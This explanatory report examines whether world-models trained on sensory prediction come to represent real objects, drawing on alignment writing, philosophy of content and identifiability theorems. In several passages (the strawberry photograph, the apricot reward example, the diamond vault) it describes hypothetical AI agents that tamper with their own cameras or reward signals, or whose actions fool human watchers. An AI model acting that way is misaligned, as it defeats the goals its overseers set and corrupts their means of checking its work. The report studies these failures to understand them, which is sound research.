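# How an Agent That Predicts Its Senses Could Learn a World-Model Containing Real Objects

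## From sensor readings to a model of the world

In machine learning, a world-model is the internal structure that a system uses to represent whatever produces its observations. An observation is what the system's sensors deliver at one moment, such as a camera frame or the angle of a robot's elbow. Engineers usually get a world-model by training a predictor, which takes in past observations, and sometimes an agent's actions, and outputs probabilities for future observations. Training rewards the predictor only for predicting observations accurately. But its users mostly want to do things like ask where the chair is or send a robot to fetch a strawberry, and for that some part of the model has to represent the chair or the strawberry. The subject here is whether prediction produces such a part, and what else might be needed.

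The idea goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry "working models" of the physical world and use them to simulate events before they happen. The term "world-model" now covers very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world-model is or what it should predict. Some generate video that a person can steer. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced on October 27, 2026, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. Others produce no images. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines world-models by their function, predicting how the relevant parts of an environment will change, and says that turning the prediction into images is optional.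 It also warns that a plausible-looking future does not prove that the model captures the effects of a robot's actions.

### Predicting the next frame

Suppose a camera with five pixels in a row is aimed at a table. Now and then somebody rolls a white ball across the table from left to right, and the ball moves one pixel per frame. A box blocks the camera's view of the third and fourth positions, so the camera records the ball at the first pixel, then at the second, then two blank frames, then the ball at the fifth. Before each frame, the predictor assigns a probability to each possible frame. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the frame that came. A correct prediction made with certainty scores 0, everything else scores below 0, and a confident mistake scores far below 0.

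Two predictors could give different probabilities at the second blank frame. The first uses only the latest frame. A blank frame usually means an empty table, so suppose it gives the ball's return a probability of 0.1. When the ball appears, it scores about −3.3 (using logarithms to base 2). The second predictor also stores a number for the ball's position behind the box and moves it one step per frame. It might give the return a probability of 0.99, which scores about −0.01. Training favours a higher total score, so it favours the second predictor.

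That number is a latent variable, a quantity that the model infers but the sensors never measure. Any predictor of a world with hidden parts needs something like it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives velocity and object permanence as examples of properties that a model can't get from a single observation and has to infer from a history of observations.

In the general case, too, the environment has a hidden state, actions change that state, and the sensors report only part of it. The predictor's score over a whole run is log p(o₁, …, o_T | a₀, …, a_T₋₁), the log-probability of all the observations o given all the actions a. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) explains how a model with latent variables defines this probability, by summing the joint probability of the observations and a latent history z over every possible z. The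 sum is far too large to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability. To do this, the model infers likely latent histories from the data. The bound is higher when those histories make the observed frames more probable, and lower when the state inferred after a frame differs from what the model's dynamics predicted before it.

The observations in this formula must match the camera's output, which fixes their meaning, but nothing fixes the meaning of the latent history z. Because the score sums over z, two models that assign the same probabilities to the same frames have the same log-probability, even if one has a number for the ball and the other has something unrecognisable.

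A model's ontology is the kinds of things it is built from. The ball-tracking predictor has an ontology of one moving body. Another predictor of the same camera's feed might have an ontology of only pixels, or of atoms. Human models are full of latent variables too. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how the parts of a model correspond to the world, points out that people infer trees, rocks and cars from raw light and sound, and that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed. The referent of a part of a model is the thing in the world it stands for, and philosophers disagree about what makes it stand for that thing.

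### The strawberry and the camera

In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) used strawberries to show what can go wrong. A teacher who wants an AI to do some task involving strawberries shows it objects through a webcam and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The AI receives only patterns of pixels with these labels, so it may learn "this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry" when the teacher means "the thing that caused these pixels is a strawberry".

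Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* uses "concept" to mean something that sorts states of the world into instances and non-instances. (Arbital was a wiki that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI alignment.) A goal concept picks out the states that an agent tries to bring about. Yudkowsky calls a goal concept sensory if it sorts states by the sensor readings themselves, and causal if it sorts them by what causes the readings. He describes the strawberry as a "proximal" cause of the pixels, but this report follows writers on perception, who normally call the strawberry a distal cause and keep "proximal" for the cause next to the sensor, such as the light on the lens.

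| Situation | Sensory concept: "these pixels" | Causal concept: "what caused these pixels" |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry on the table, camera working | instance | instance |
| Empty table, camera working | not an instance | not an instance |
| Photograph of a strawberry in front of the lens | instance | not an instance |
| Strawberry on the table, cap on the lens | not an instance | instance |

If the teacher's lessons contain only the situations in the top two rows, every label fits both concepts, and more lessons of the same kind won't separate them. The two goals lead to different behavior once the agent can reach its own camera. Suppose fetching a strawberry takes an hour and holding up a photograph of one takes a second. An agent with the sensory goal would hold up the photograph, while an agent with the causal goal would fetch the strawberry, even if its lens cap were on.

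Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same problem using variables, with an apricot on a plate as the goal. Let E₁ be 1 when the apricot is there and 0 otherwise, and let R be the agent's reward signal. During training, the designers clip the agent's actions to a narrow range within which R always equals E₁. Later they widen the range, and some of the new actions make R equal 1 while E₁ is 0, with less effort than supplying a real apricot. The page predicts that an agent trained in the ordinary way would supply apricots at first and then switch to the easier actions, though nobody had run this toy problem when the page was written. Adding a second signal that reports tampering with R doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent can tamper with that signal too.

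Besides pixels, a learner can wrongly learn the process that produces its labels. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a farm grows a strawberry, one person sets it on a pedestal, and a second person looks at it, judges it and presses a button to label it. "Whatever gets the button pressed" fits the labels at least as well as "strawberry" does, and fits them better once there are mistakes. If the second person slips and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, only the first concept fits that label. So fitting the labels more closely may lead the learner to the concept of what gets the button pressed instead of the concept of a strawberry.

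### Representing, finding and pursuing

The strawberry example combines three separate questions: whether the model represents the strawberry at all, whether anyone can find that representation if it exists, and whether people can get the agent to pursue goals about the strawberry rather than its pixels.

An agent that holds a photograph of a strawberry up to its camera has the wrong goal, but its model of the world may still be excellent. To work out that a print produces the same frames as the fruit with much less effort, an agent would normally need a model that distinguishes prints from fruit. This behaviour is therefore, if anything, weak evidence that the model does contain strawberries.

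A representation can also exist without anyone being able to find it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a diamond kept in a vault and watched by a camera. A predictor takes the camera's frames and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the frames that would follow. Some sequences are too complicated for people to understand, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or doctor the camera, so that people still see a diamond in the predicted video. If the predictor forecast those frames by working through what the actions would do, the swap must be represented somewhere in its internal calculation. This holds by construction in the case that Christiano and colleagues analyse, because their predictor infers the value of every variable in a network of causes and effects. They grant that a real predictor would be messier and might use simple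 heuristics or correlations, in which case the argument is weaker.

This section covers how a world-model represents objects and how to find them in it. Setting goals is a further problem. Some proposals for it, such as training an agent not to tamper with its reward, do not involve looking for the strawberry in the model.

In practice, it is hard to separate even the question of whether a model represents something from the question of whether we can find it, because every test of what a model contains depends on a method for reading it. Xie and Alanwar (2026) faced this problem in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, where they tested V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts abstract features of the hidden parts of a clip instead of their pixels. They first showed it films of impossible events, in which an object leaves a closed hand, and measured its prediction error. The error varied with the amount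 of motion in the film, not with the moment that human viewers rated as surprising. Either the model had no expectation about the object or prediction error was the wrong way to detect one, and this experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Four tests for a strawberry

A successful world-model should represent a strawberry as still there when it is hidden and as the same object from different viewpoints. It should also distinguish the strawberry from a picture or a fake, and still be able to represent it after adopting a better theory of matter. A model can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

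The hiding test has the most direct measurements. After the failure with the films, Xie and Alanwar rendered pairs of clips in which a ball moves into a strip of the image that they conceal from the model. The ball carries on in one clip and vanishes in the other, and the clips are identical outside the strip. They then checked which clip was closer to what the predictor filled in for the strip. In one of the three model sizes, the filling was closer to the clip with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment of hiding and in none 0.27 seconds later. The information was still present in the encoder, the component that turns frames into features. In clips where a box closes over the ball, a simple readout of the encoder could still be used to identify what was inside up to 3.5 seconds later, but the same kind of readout found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs half a second after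 the box closed.

The result depends on the set-up. When the experimenters also hid 90% of the rest of the image, as in the model's original training, the same model size kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, and a faint trace of the ball survived even in the main experiment. Still, the result shows that one part of a system can represent an object while the part that makes predictions fails to use that representation.

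Users of video generators see a cruder form of the same failure. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports objects that abruptly change or vanish during scenes lasting a few minutes. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a 300-question test of permanence and solidity and used human ratings to rank 14 video generation models on it. Such a test scores the finished video, so it gives only indirect evidence about what happens inside the model.

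The viewpoint test moves the camera while the strawberry stays still. Frames taken from above and from the side share almost no pixel values, but the part of the model that represents the strawberry should stay the same. It should also change when the strawberry changes, since a variable stuck at one value would stay the same too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists viewpoint, lighting, texture and sensor noise among the details that a good compressed representation discards. Scoring the model on raw frames discourages this to some extent, because those details make up most of a frame and all of them affect the score.

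The fake test is harder. Moving the camera sideways exposes a photograph, but a good plastic strawberry looks right from every side. It differs from a real one in where it came from and what would happen if somebody bit it or left it out for a week. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a simpler version, set in a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors watch two cells. Sometimes the second sensor fires 100 steps after the first because a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, has passed through both cells, and sometimes this happens by coincidence. The readings are the same in both cases, but a part of the model that represents gliders should respond only when there is a real one. If no present or future reading would differ between the plastic strawberry and the real fruit, telling them apart would not improve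 the predictor's score.

The theory test concerns what happens when the model's ontology changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of diamond, which seems easy to define precisely as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose an AI's model has atoms as its basic pieces, with carbon coded as type 6. A programmer can find the diamonds by counting type-6 pieces bound to four other type-6 pieces. If the AI then moves to a better model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the programmer's rule finds no diamonds, even though the diamonds in the world haven't changed. Strawberries, likewise, didn't change when physicists developed quantum field theory. The article predicts that the rule would fail well before the AI discovered any new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to break it.

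## What makes part of a model stand for an object

In the diamond example, a programmer could read the AI's model because its type-6 pieces stood for carbon atoms. When a network learns its own model, nobody assigns meanings to the pieces, so something else must determine what each piece stands for.

Suppose a network that predicts a webcam's frames has an internal state, R, which switches on when somebody puts a strawberry on the table. The strawberry causes R, but so do the red light bouncing off it and the pattern of pixel values that the light produces. What makes R stand for the strawberry, rather than for the light or the pixel values? Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, introduces it through a "crude causal theory" that Jerry Fodor described in 1987, on which a representation is about whatever reliably causes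 it. On this theory, a thought that cows cause would be about cows, but it would be just as much about cow-shaped impressions on the retina. Nobody accepts the crude theory, but Garson finds the same problem in its more refined successors.

Garson distinguishes this from the vertical problem, which is that even if R is about the thing on the table, it might represent it as a strawberry, as something edible, or just as something red and roughly conical. A wax strawberry raises the vertical problem because it really is a red, roughly conical thing on the table.

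A good answer must also allow for mistakes. Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* that every representation, whether a belief or a map, divides the ways the world could be into those that make it true and those that don't. If R stood for whatever switched it on, R could never be false.

### Information and function

In Fred Dretske's early theory (1981), a state N indicates a condition F if F always holds when N occurs (P(F | N) = 1), and N stands for whatever it indicated while the system was learning. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, grants that this gives a definite answer to what a state is about, but objects that it allows mistakes only after the system leaves the environment it learned in. Real learners make mistakes while they learn, and experts go on improving for decades. Dretske later relaxed the requirement, but this leaves too many candidates for what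 a state stands for. A state that makes a bird peck might correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. All of these correlate with getting fed, so rewarding the bird for pecking doesn't determine which one the state stands for.

If R stood for whatever it correlates with perfectly, it would stand for the network's frames rather than for fruit. The network computes R from its frames, so R is on exactly when the frames so far belong to some enormous set. Its correlation with fruit is imperfect if even one photograph of fruit turns it on. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that newer informational theories still don't fully explain error and pick out the wrong link in the causal chain from object to representation. They attribute both problems to the theories' reliance on information alone.

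The usual addition is function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. Teleosemantic theories explain content in terms of such functions. In Karen Neander's version, a state is about C if some mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to C. Garson's example is a cluster of cells in a toad's midbrain that fires when a worm goes by. Evolution kept the mechanism because it responded to worms, so the firing stands for a worm, or something close to that. If the cells fire when there is no worm, the mechanism has malfunctioned and the toad has misrepresented the world.

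But the mechanism responded to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so responding to those patterns is also its function. Neander's solution is that the state is about the worm because the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, while the worm carries none about the pattern. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte, 2018) showed that this rule can pick out too distant a cause. Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad perceives potassium. But Neander wanted perception to represent only surface properties, such as size, shape and motion.

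Ruth Millikan, another founder of teleosemantics, explains what a signal stands for by looking at whatever uses it. A honeybee's dance stands for the location of nectar because the bees that follow it succeed only if there is nectar there. In animals, this approach favors external objects over sensory images as what signals stand for, since a toad has to catch a worm to be fed, not just have an image of one on its retina. In a pure predictor, though, the part that uses R outputs probabilities for frames, and it does its job whenever the right frames arrive. Millikan's approach therefore gives more reason to attribute states about strawberries to a robot that has to pick them than to a network that only watches them.

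### Many patterns, one object

Schulte's own solution relies on perceptual constancy. A tennis ball flying towards you looks about the same size throughout, though its image on your retina keeps growing. A white sheet of paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge treated constancies like these as the distinguishing feature of perceptual representation, and Schulte uses them to determine what a perception is about. If R switches on for a strawberry seen from above, from the side and in shadow, it must be about the strawberry, which all three views have in common. It can't be about any one of the pixel patterns, because it switches on for the others too.

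A critic can answer that R is about a long list of alternative patterns. Schulte blocks this answer with a "naturalness" condition, which picks the cause that is least like a list. Where several natural causes remain, an "immediacy" condition picks the nearest, so the toad perceives a red speck and not potassium. Garson agrees that content shouldn't be a list, but finds the naturalness condition ad hoc and prefers a solution that Dretske proposed in 1986. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can also learn new signs of them, such as a smell. No fixed list of sensory patterns covers everything that might come to trigger the rat's snake state, so the snake is the only constant thing the state could be about. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replied that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable, partly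 because it has trouble with responses that change over time.

Both proposals are hard to apply to networks. Engineers often stop training a network before they release it, and after that a fixed, possibly enormous, set of frames activates R. Such a network can't learn new signs of strawberries as the rat learns new signs of snakes, unless its past training counts. Naturalness depends on the vocabulary. English has a single word for a strawberry and needs a very long list to describe the frames that show one, but in an ontology of pixels each frame is easy to describe and the strawberry needs a long list.

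### Learning from mistakes

Buckner's theory appeals to a representation's likely future revisions rather than its past. A representation stands for the property in the system's environment that it would probably track better if the system's error correction revised it. In his example, an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck and so expects quacking and feathers. When these fail to appear, it has evidence of a mistake, and it might give more weight to quacking next time. Its duck representation was imperfect, but it already stood for ducks because such revisions would probably make it track ducks better.

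Buckner argues that the animal can notice an error without first knowing what its representation stands for, so the account is not circular. The animal only has to compare the sensory features it expected with those it received. Those features already have simpler contents, which evolution or basic conditioning supplied. Not every revision counts as correct, because a bad one leads to more errors and tends not to last.

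Buckner illustrates the process with a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The model is a small network that predicts its next input through a middle layer with fewer units than the input. Learning to predict makes the network represent patterns differently when they lead to different outcomes, as when a wine drinker slowly learns to tell claret from Burgundy. The shortage of units makes it represent patterns similarly when they lead to the same outcome. Buckner expects that in a simple animal's environment, the stable categories that result will mostly be natural kinds.

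The theory treats a frog and a child differently. Frogs snap at BB pellets as well as flies and never learn to stop, so Buckner denies them the richer kind of content. His three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty", but she would learn to tell tigers from cats, so her word meant cat even when she misapplied it.

The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching, but they might be reacting only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. In an experiment published by Buckner, Bugnyar and Reber in 2016, ravens first learned to steal food after watching through a peephole where an experimenter hid it. Later they hid food next to an open peephole while recorded raven sounds played on the other side. They behaved as if another raven were watching, although they could see no gaze. Buckner concludes that they represented seeing, since they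 could use a new sign of it in a new situation. An analogous experiment on R would test whether the network could learn to use a new sign of strawberries, and whether its existing expectations about strawberries would then carry over.

This theory is of limited help with a network that takes camera input, for two reasons. A network that no longer learns is in the same position as the frog, however accurate its predictions. The theory also depends on the most stable, least error-prone solution corresponding to objects. That is a reasonable assumption for animals that eat, touch and get hurt by things, but it's less clear for a system whose only errors are about pixels.

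### Functions that training might supply

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) applied teleosemantics to language models, which receive only text. They asked whether the vectors inside such a model could refer to dogs or uranium, or whether its output gets its meaning only from the people who read it. In the final version (2026), they argue that for a state to refer to a thing, it must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

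Language models meet the information condition indirectly, through text written by people who were dealing with the world. Most people can likewise think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Selection is harder to show, since basic training rewards a model only for predicting the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which developers tune the model to give factually accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, so this tuning favours internal states that carry the right information about the world.

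Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model needs fewer parameters to track the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found directions in its internal activity that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a square in this encoding, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to certain domains, because Othello has fixed pieces and strict rules and most text does not.

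If a randomly initialised network happened to get exactly the same parameters as a trained one, it would behave identically, but under the history condition its states would, oddly, refer to nothing. So to establish what a network's states stand for, someone would have to know how it was trained as well as what its parameters are.

The blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which shares its title with the paper, extends the theory to images and robots. A model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Attaching an already trained language model to a robot's body doesn't give it that history either, unless the robot's successes and failures go on to shape the model's states. The post describes recent models trained on images, language and actions together as more promising, because some of their states survive training by helping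 them choose actions that work. Even then, those states might represent features of the world that matter for prediction or control but match no human concept.

Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that grounding, if it is real, is not a linguistic relation, so theorists who try to specify it only produce more descriptions. That may be true, but we can still learn what grounding requires from a description of it, just as we can learn what digestion requires from a description of digestion.

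The toad's problem is more serious for a predictor. Training kept R because it improved the predicted frames, which it did by tracking both strawberries and earlier frames. Somebody who wants a robot to fetch the fruit and ignore the photograph has a practical reason to care whether R stands for strawberries or for earlier frames, though Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exactly determinate content misguided once a theory of content is treated as a scientific one.

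### Two positions from AI alignment

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth starts from human values. People want others, including people they will never meet, to be happy and not just seem happy. Wentworth models a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function, whose inputs are mostly latent variables in the person's own world-model. To help such a person, an AI needs to know which features of the world, or of its own model, correspond to those variables, and what it means for a feature to correspond to one. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

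Sometimes a person cares about something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts, so the AI has nothing in the world to improve. In other cases the AI might be wrong about what people's values depend on. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank worlds low when they notice mass graves in news pictures, and the AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news. Watching what people do can't fully solve this, because their choices depend on their estimates of the latent variables, not the variables' true values.

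Wentworth is more hopeful about trees. Trees grow across the Earth, and examining one probably tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could find the pattern they share. His later work on natural latents develops this idea. The pointers problem is more demanding than the problem of distal content in one respect, because solving it requires a translation into another agent's model as well as a referent in the world.

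Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, takes a more relaxed view of reference. Suppose a real object, such as a machine, affects an agent's senses, and a learning algorithm builds a model to predict the resulting inputs. Often, though not always, part of the model ends up with a structure like the machine's. Byrnes thinks this is obviously because a matching structure predicts well, since a match by chance would be astronomically unlikely. A person's model of socks matches real socks because it includes thousands of facts like "socks stretch" and "socks go on feet", because the person learned it from real socks, and because it becomes active and predicts well when socks are in view.

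A critic replied that people can think about whatever is in a closed suitcase even though nothing in their model resembles the sock inside. Byrnes answered that they still know roughly where it is and how big it could be, and that partial knowledge is the normal case. He sees no need for a sharp rule about what a thought is about, and would describe unclear cases in more words. This approach works when someone can examine both the model and the world, but it is less useful to an engineer who must choose one variable in a network as a robot's goal. It is also an open question how often predictive learning produces a part of the model that matches a real object.

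### A hidden, a wax and a recorded strawberry

Suppose R is on in three situations. In the first, a bowl covers a real strawberry that the camera saw earlier. In the second, a wax strawberry is on the table. In the third, the table is empty and somebody is feeding the network recorded frames of a strawberry that was eaten last week. The comparison table shows the result of applying each account to R, using the perfect-correlation version of the informational account.

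| Account | Strawberry under a bowl | Wax strawberry | Recorded frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | correct, but about the frames | correct, but about the frames | correct, but about the frames |
| Selected function | correct, if R survived training by tracking fruit | mistaken, if training favoured real fruit over look-alikes | mistaken, if R's function is to track what is there now |
| Constancy | no clear verdict | correct, about a shape and colour | mistaken, because nothing of that shape is there |
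| Error correction | correct | mistaken, if revision would separate wax from fruit | mistaken, if revision would separate recordings from live frames |
| Structural match | good match | matches the outside only | matches last week's fruit, not today's table |

The constancy account barely applies to the bowl case, because it explains how different patterns of light from one object produce the same state, and no light from the hidden strawberry reaches the camera. In the wax case, the account implies that the state represents the surface rather than the fruit, because wax and real fruit have the same kind of surface and Schulte's immediacy condition selects the nearer cause.

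The recording is a hard case for selected functions because developers often train video models on recordings. If R came from such training, its function may be to track what was in front of the camera during filming, in which case last week's strawberry makes R correct. A network that learned from a live camera could have the same R with a different function.

Suppose somebody eats the hidden strawberry while the camera is off, puts the bowl back, and nobody ever lifts it again. No later frame will show that the strawberry is gone, so the network will never register an error. On Buckner's account, R can still be mistaken, because what R stands for depends on where revision would generally lead, not on whether this particular mistake is discovered. Similarly, on Wentworth's view of values, a person who wanted the strawberry to be under the bowl hasn't got what they wanted, even if they never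 find out.

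## Why accurate prediction does not fix what a model contains

The comparison of hidden, wax and recorded strawberries assumed that the network has a state R that switches on for strawberries, but a network could predict well without one. For the camera that watches a ball roll behind a box, one predictor could keep a number for the ball's position. Another could keep a table that lists every sequence of recent frames, such as "ball at the first pixel, ball at the second, blank, blank", beside the frame that usually follows. Both give the same probabilities and get the same score, but nothing in the table represents the ball's position. Nobody could build such a table for a real camera, because it would need more rows than the universe has atoms. So if real predictors contain objects, the reason must be something besides accuracy, such as their limited size or the way they learn.

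### AIXI and unreadable programs

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, takes prediction to its limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes how it works. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and treats every computer program that could be producing its inputs as a hypothesis. Each program takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts, such as the bits from a webcam, along with rewards. The agent drops the programs that don't match its history and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. Its prediction is a weighted average over the programs q that are left:

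P(next input | history, action) = Σ P(q) · P(next input | q, history, action)

In the usual version, each extra bit in the length of a program q halves P(q). AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI, so theorists also discuss AIXI-tl, which considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and run within time t.

Suppose somebody wants AIXI-tl to maximise the amount of diamond in the world instead of its reward. For every program still under consideration, they need to determine how much diamond it predicts after each possible action. They know what the program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the webcam. The rest of the program might include a model of the room that is accurate to the atom, but they don't know its format or where to look for it. A rule that finds diamonds in one program, such as counting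 type-6 pieces bound to four others, doesn't work in the next. Arbital concludes that there is no general rule for deriving a statement about diamonds from an arbitrary successful program.

Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a program that simulates a whole universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation that evolved there, and gives it a motive to predict the webcam's next bits. The program's predictions might be excellent, but a programmer's rule for finding the diamonds would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the superintelligence, decode its thoughts and find whatever concept there resembled "diamond". Even then, the rule would work only if the superintelligence had happened to calculate how much diamond there was in the outer universe.

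Arbital doesn't prove that no rule exists, and a tight time limit would exclude this program, since simulating a universe is slow. But the example shows that a program can predict a webcam's output well while having very little in common with the world.

One way around the difficulty is to define the goal over percepts instead of diamonds. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) points out that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however much the agent's theory of the world changes, so a goal defined over percepts never loses its meaning. AIXI's reward works like this. But an agent whose goal is to see a strawberry can achieve it by holding a photograph of one up to its own lens.

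Arbital's preferred direction is a "transparent prior", which allows only hypotheses written in a format that people know how to search. Its example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which from one moment to the next. A programmer can search such a network for the cause of a picture of a diamond, but that search makes no sense in an arbitrary program. Allowing only simulations of classical atoms would make diamonds even easier to find, but only until the agent learned that atoms have parts. Restricting hypotheses to dynamic Bayesian networks need not reduce the range of inputs the agent can predict. This generality is also a weakness, because the network's most natural way to represent its environment might be to simulate some other, unreadable program.

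### Two balls and a rotation

Suppose the transparent prior works perfectly. Every hypothesis is a short list of latent variables and a renderer that turns them into a frame, and engineers can inspect all of it. The data may still not determine what the variables are.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give different probabilities for the observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple case where this fails. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and displays heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so we can't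 tell which pair the computer used, however many results we see.

The same thing can happen with objects. Suppose a red ball and a blue ball sit on two parallel tracks, at distances s₁ and s₂ to the right of the middle. For each frame, s₁ and s₂ are drawn afresh and independently from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Model A has s₁ and s₂ as its latent variables and a renderer that draws the balls at those positions.

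Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for two Gaussians made in this way, zero covariance means they are independent. So model B can draw u and v from two independent standard Gaussians, compute s₁ = (u + v)/√2 and s₂ = (u − v)/√2, and pass these to the same renderer. Model B then gives every frame the same probability as model A.

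But neither u nor v is the position of a ball. If the red ball moves one unit to the right, u and v both rise by about 0.71. If u alone rises by one unit, both balls move right by about 0.71. If v alone rises, the red ball moves right and the blue ball moves left. So model B has no variable that stands for the red ball. Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many models like it.

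Model B hasn't lost any information, since (u + v)/√2 is the red ball's position. Someone who knew where the ball was in a few frames could work out this formula and use it from then on. But the frames alone give no reason to choose that combination of u and v over any other.

A similar symmetry can leave the direction of cause and effect undetermined. Let x₁ be the position of a ball and x₂ the position of its shadow, both scaled to be standard Gaussians, with a correlation of 0.8. One model sets x₂ = 0.8x₁ plus noise, so the ball moves the shadow. Another sets x₁ = 0.8x₂ plus noise, so the shadow moves the ball. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the two models fit such data equally well. A passive observer could use either to make predictions, but a robot that used the second might try to move the ball by pushing its shadow.

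### What the theorems rule out

The rotated latents stay independent only because the balls' positions are Gaussian. Suppose instead that each ball is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. On a graph of s₁ against s₂, the possible positions fill a square. Rotating by 45 degrees stands the square on one corner, so u can reach its maximum of √2 only when both balls are at the far right, which forces v to be 0. The rotated latents are then no longer independent, and a learner that requires independent latents can reject model B.

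Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, relies on this. Suppose each observed signal is a weighted sum of independent sources, as when several microphones pick up the same few voices. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) recounts Pierre Comon's 1994 result that the true sources can then be recovered, apart from their order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

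A camera doesn't produce weighted sums, though, because a pixel's brightness jumps when a ball covers it and otherwise doesn't depend on where the ball is. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proves that this more general, nonlinear kind of mixing always has infinitely many solutions unless something restricts the mixing function.

The construction behind this goes back to Georges Darmois in the early 1950s and is easy to apply to the two balls. The first latent can be any mixture of their positions, say w = s₁ + s₂. The second is the current frame's percentile when all frames with the same w are ranked by the blue ball's position. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever w is, so the second latent is independent of the first. Together the latents determine both positions, and so the frame. Stretching each latent can then give it any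 distribution a learner might expect. The two latents pass every test for independent sources, yet w still mixes the two balls' positions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) concludes that, in the nonlinear case, finding independent components is a different task from finding the true sources.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the argument to the neural networks of the time. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as the position of one ball, changes only one number in the representation. The paper proves that for any two or more independent latents z whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of the latents unchanged but make every new latent depend on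 every old one (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). A model built on f(z) therefore produces the same frames, with the same probabilities, as a model built on z. A representation that separates the latents of one model mixes those of the other, and a learner can't tell from the frames which model is true. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this is true even with infinite data.

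These theorems show that no method can be certain to give each object its own variable if it receives only separate frames and assumes nothing about how they arose except that the latents are independent. They establish that scrambled models exist, but not that training will produce one. They also don't imply that a scrambled model lacks information about the objects. Locatello and colleagues proved their version only for independent latents, though they expected it to extend to others.

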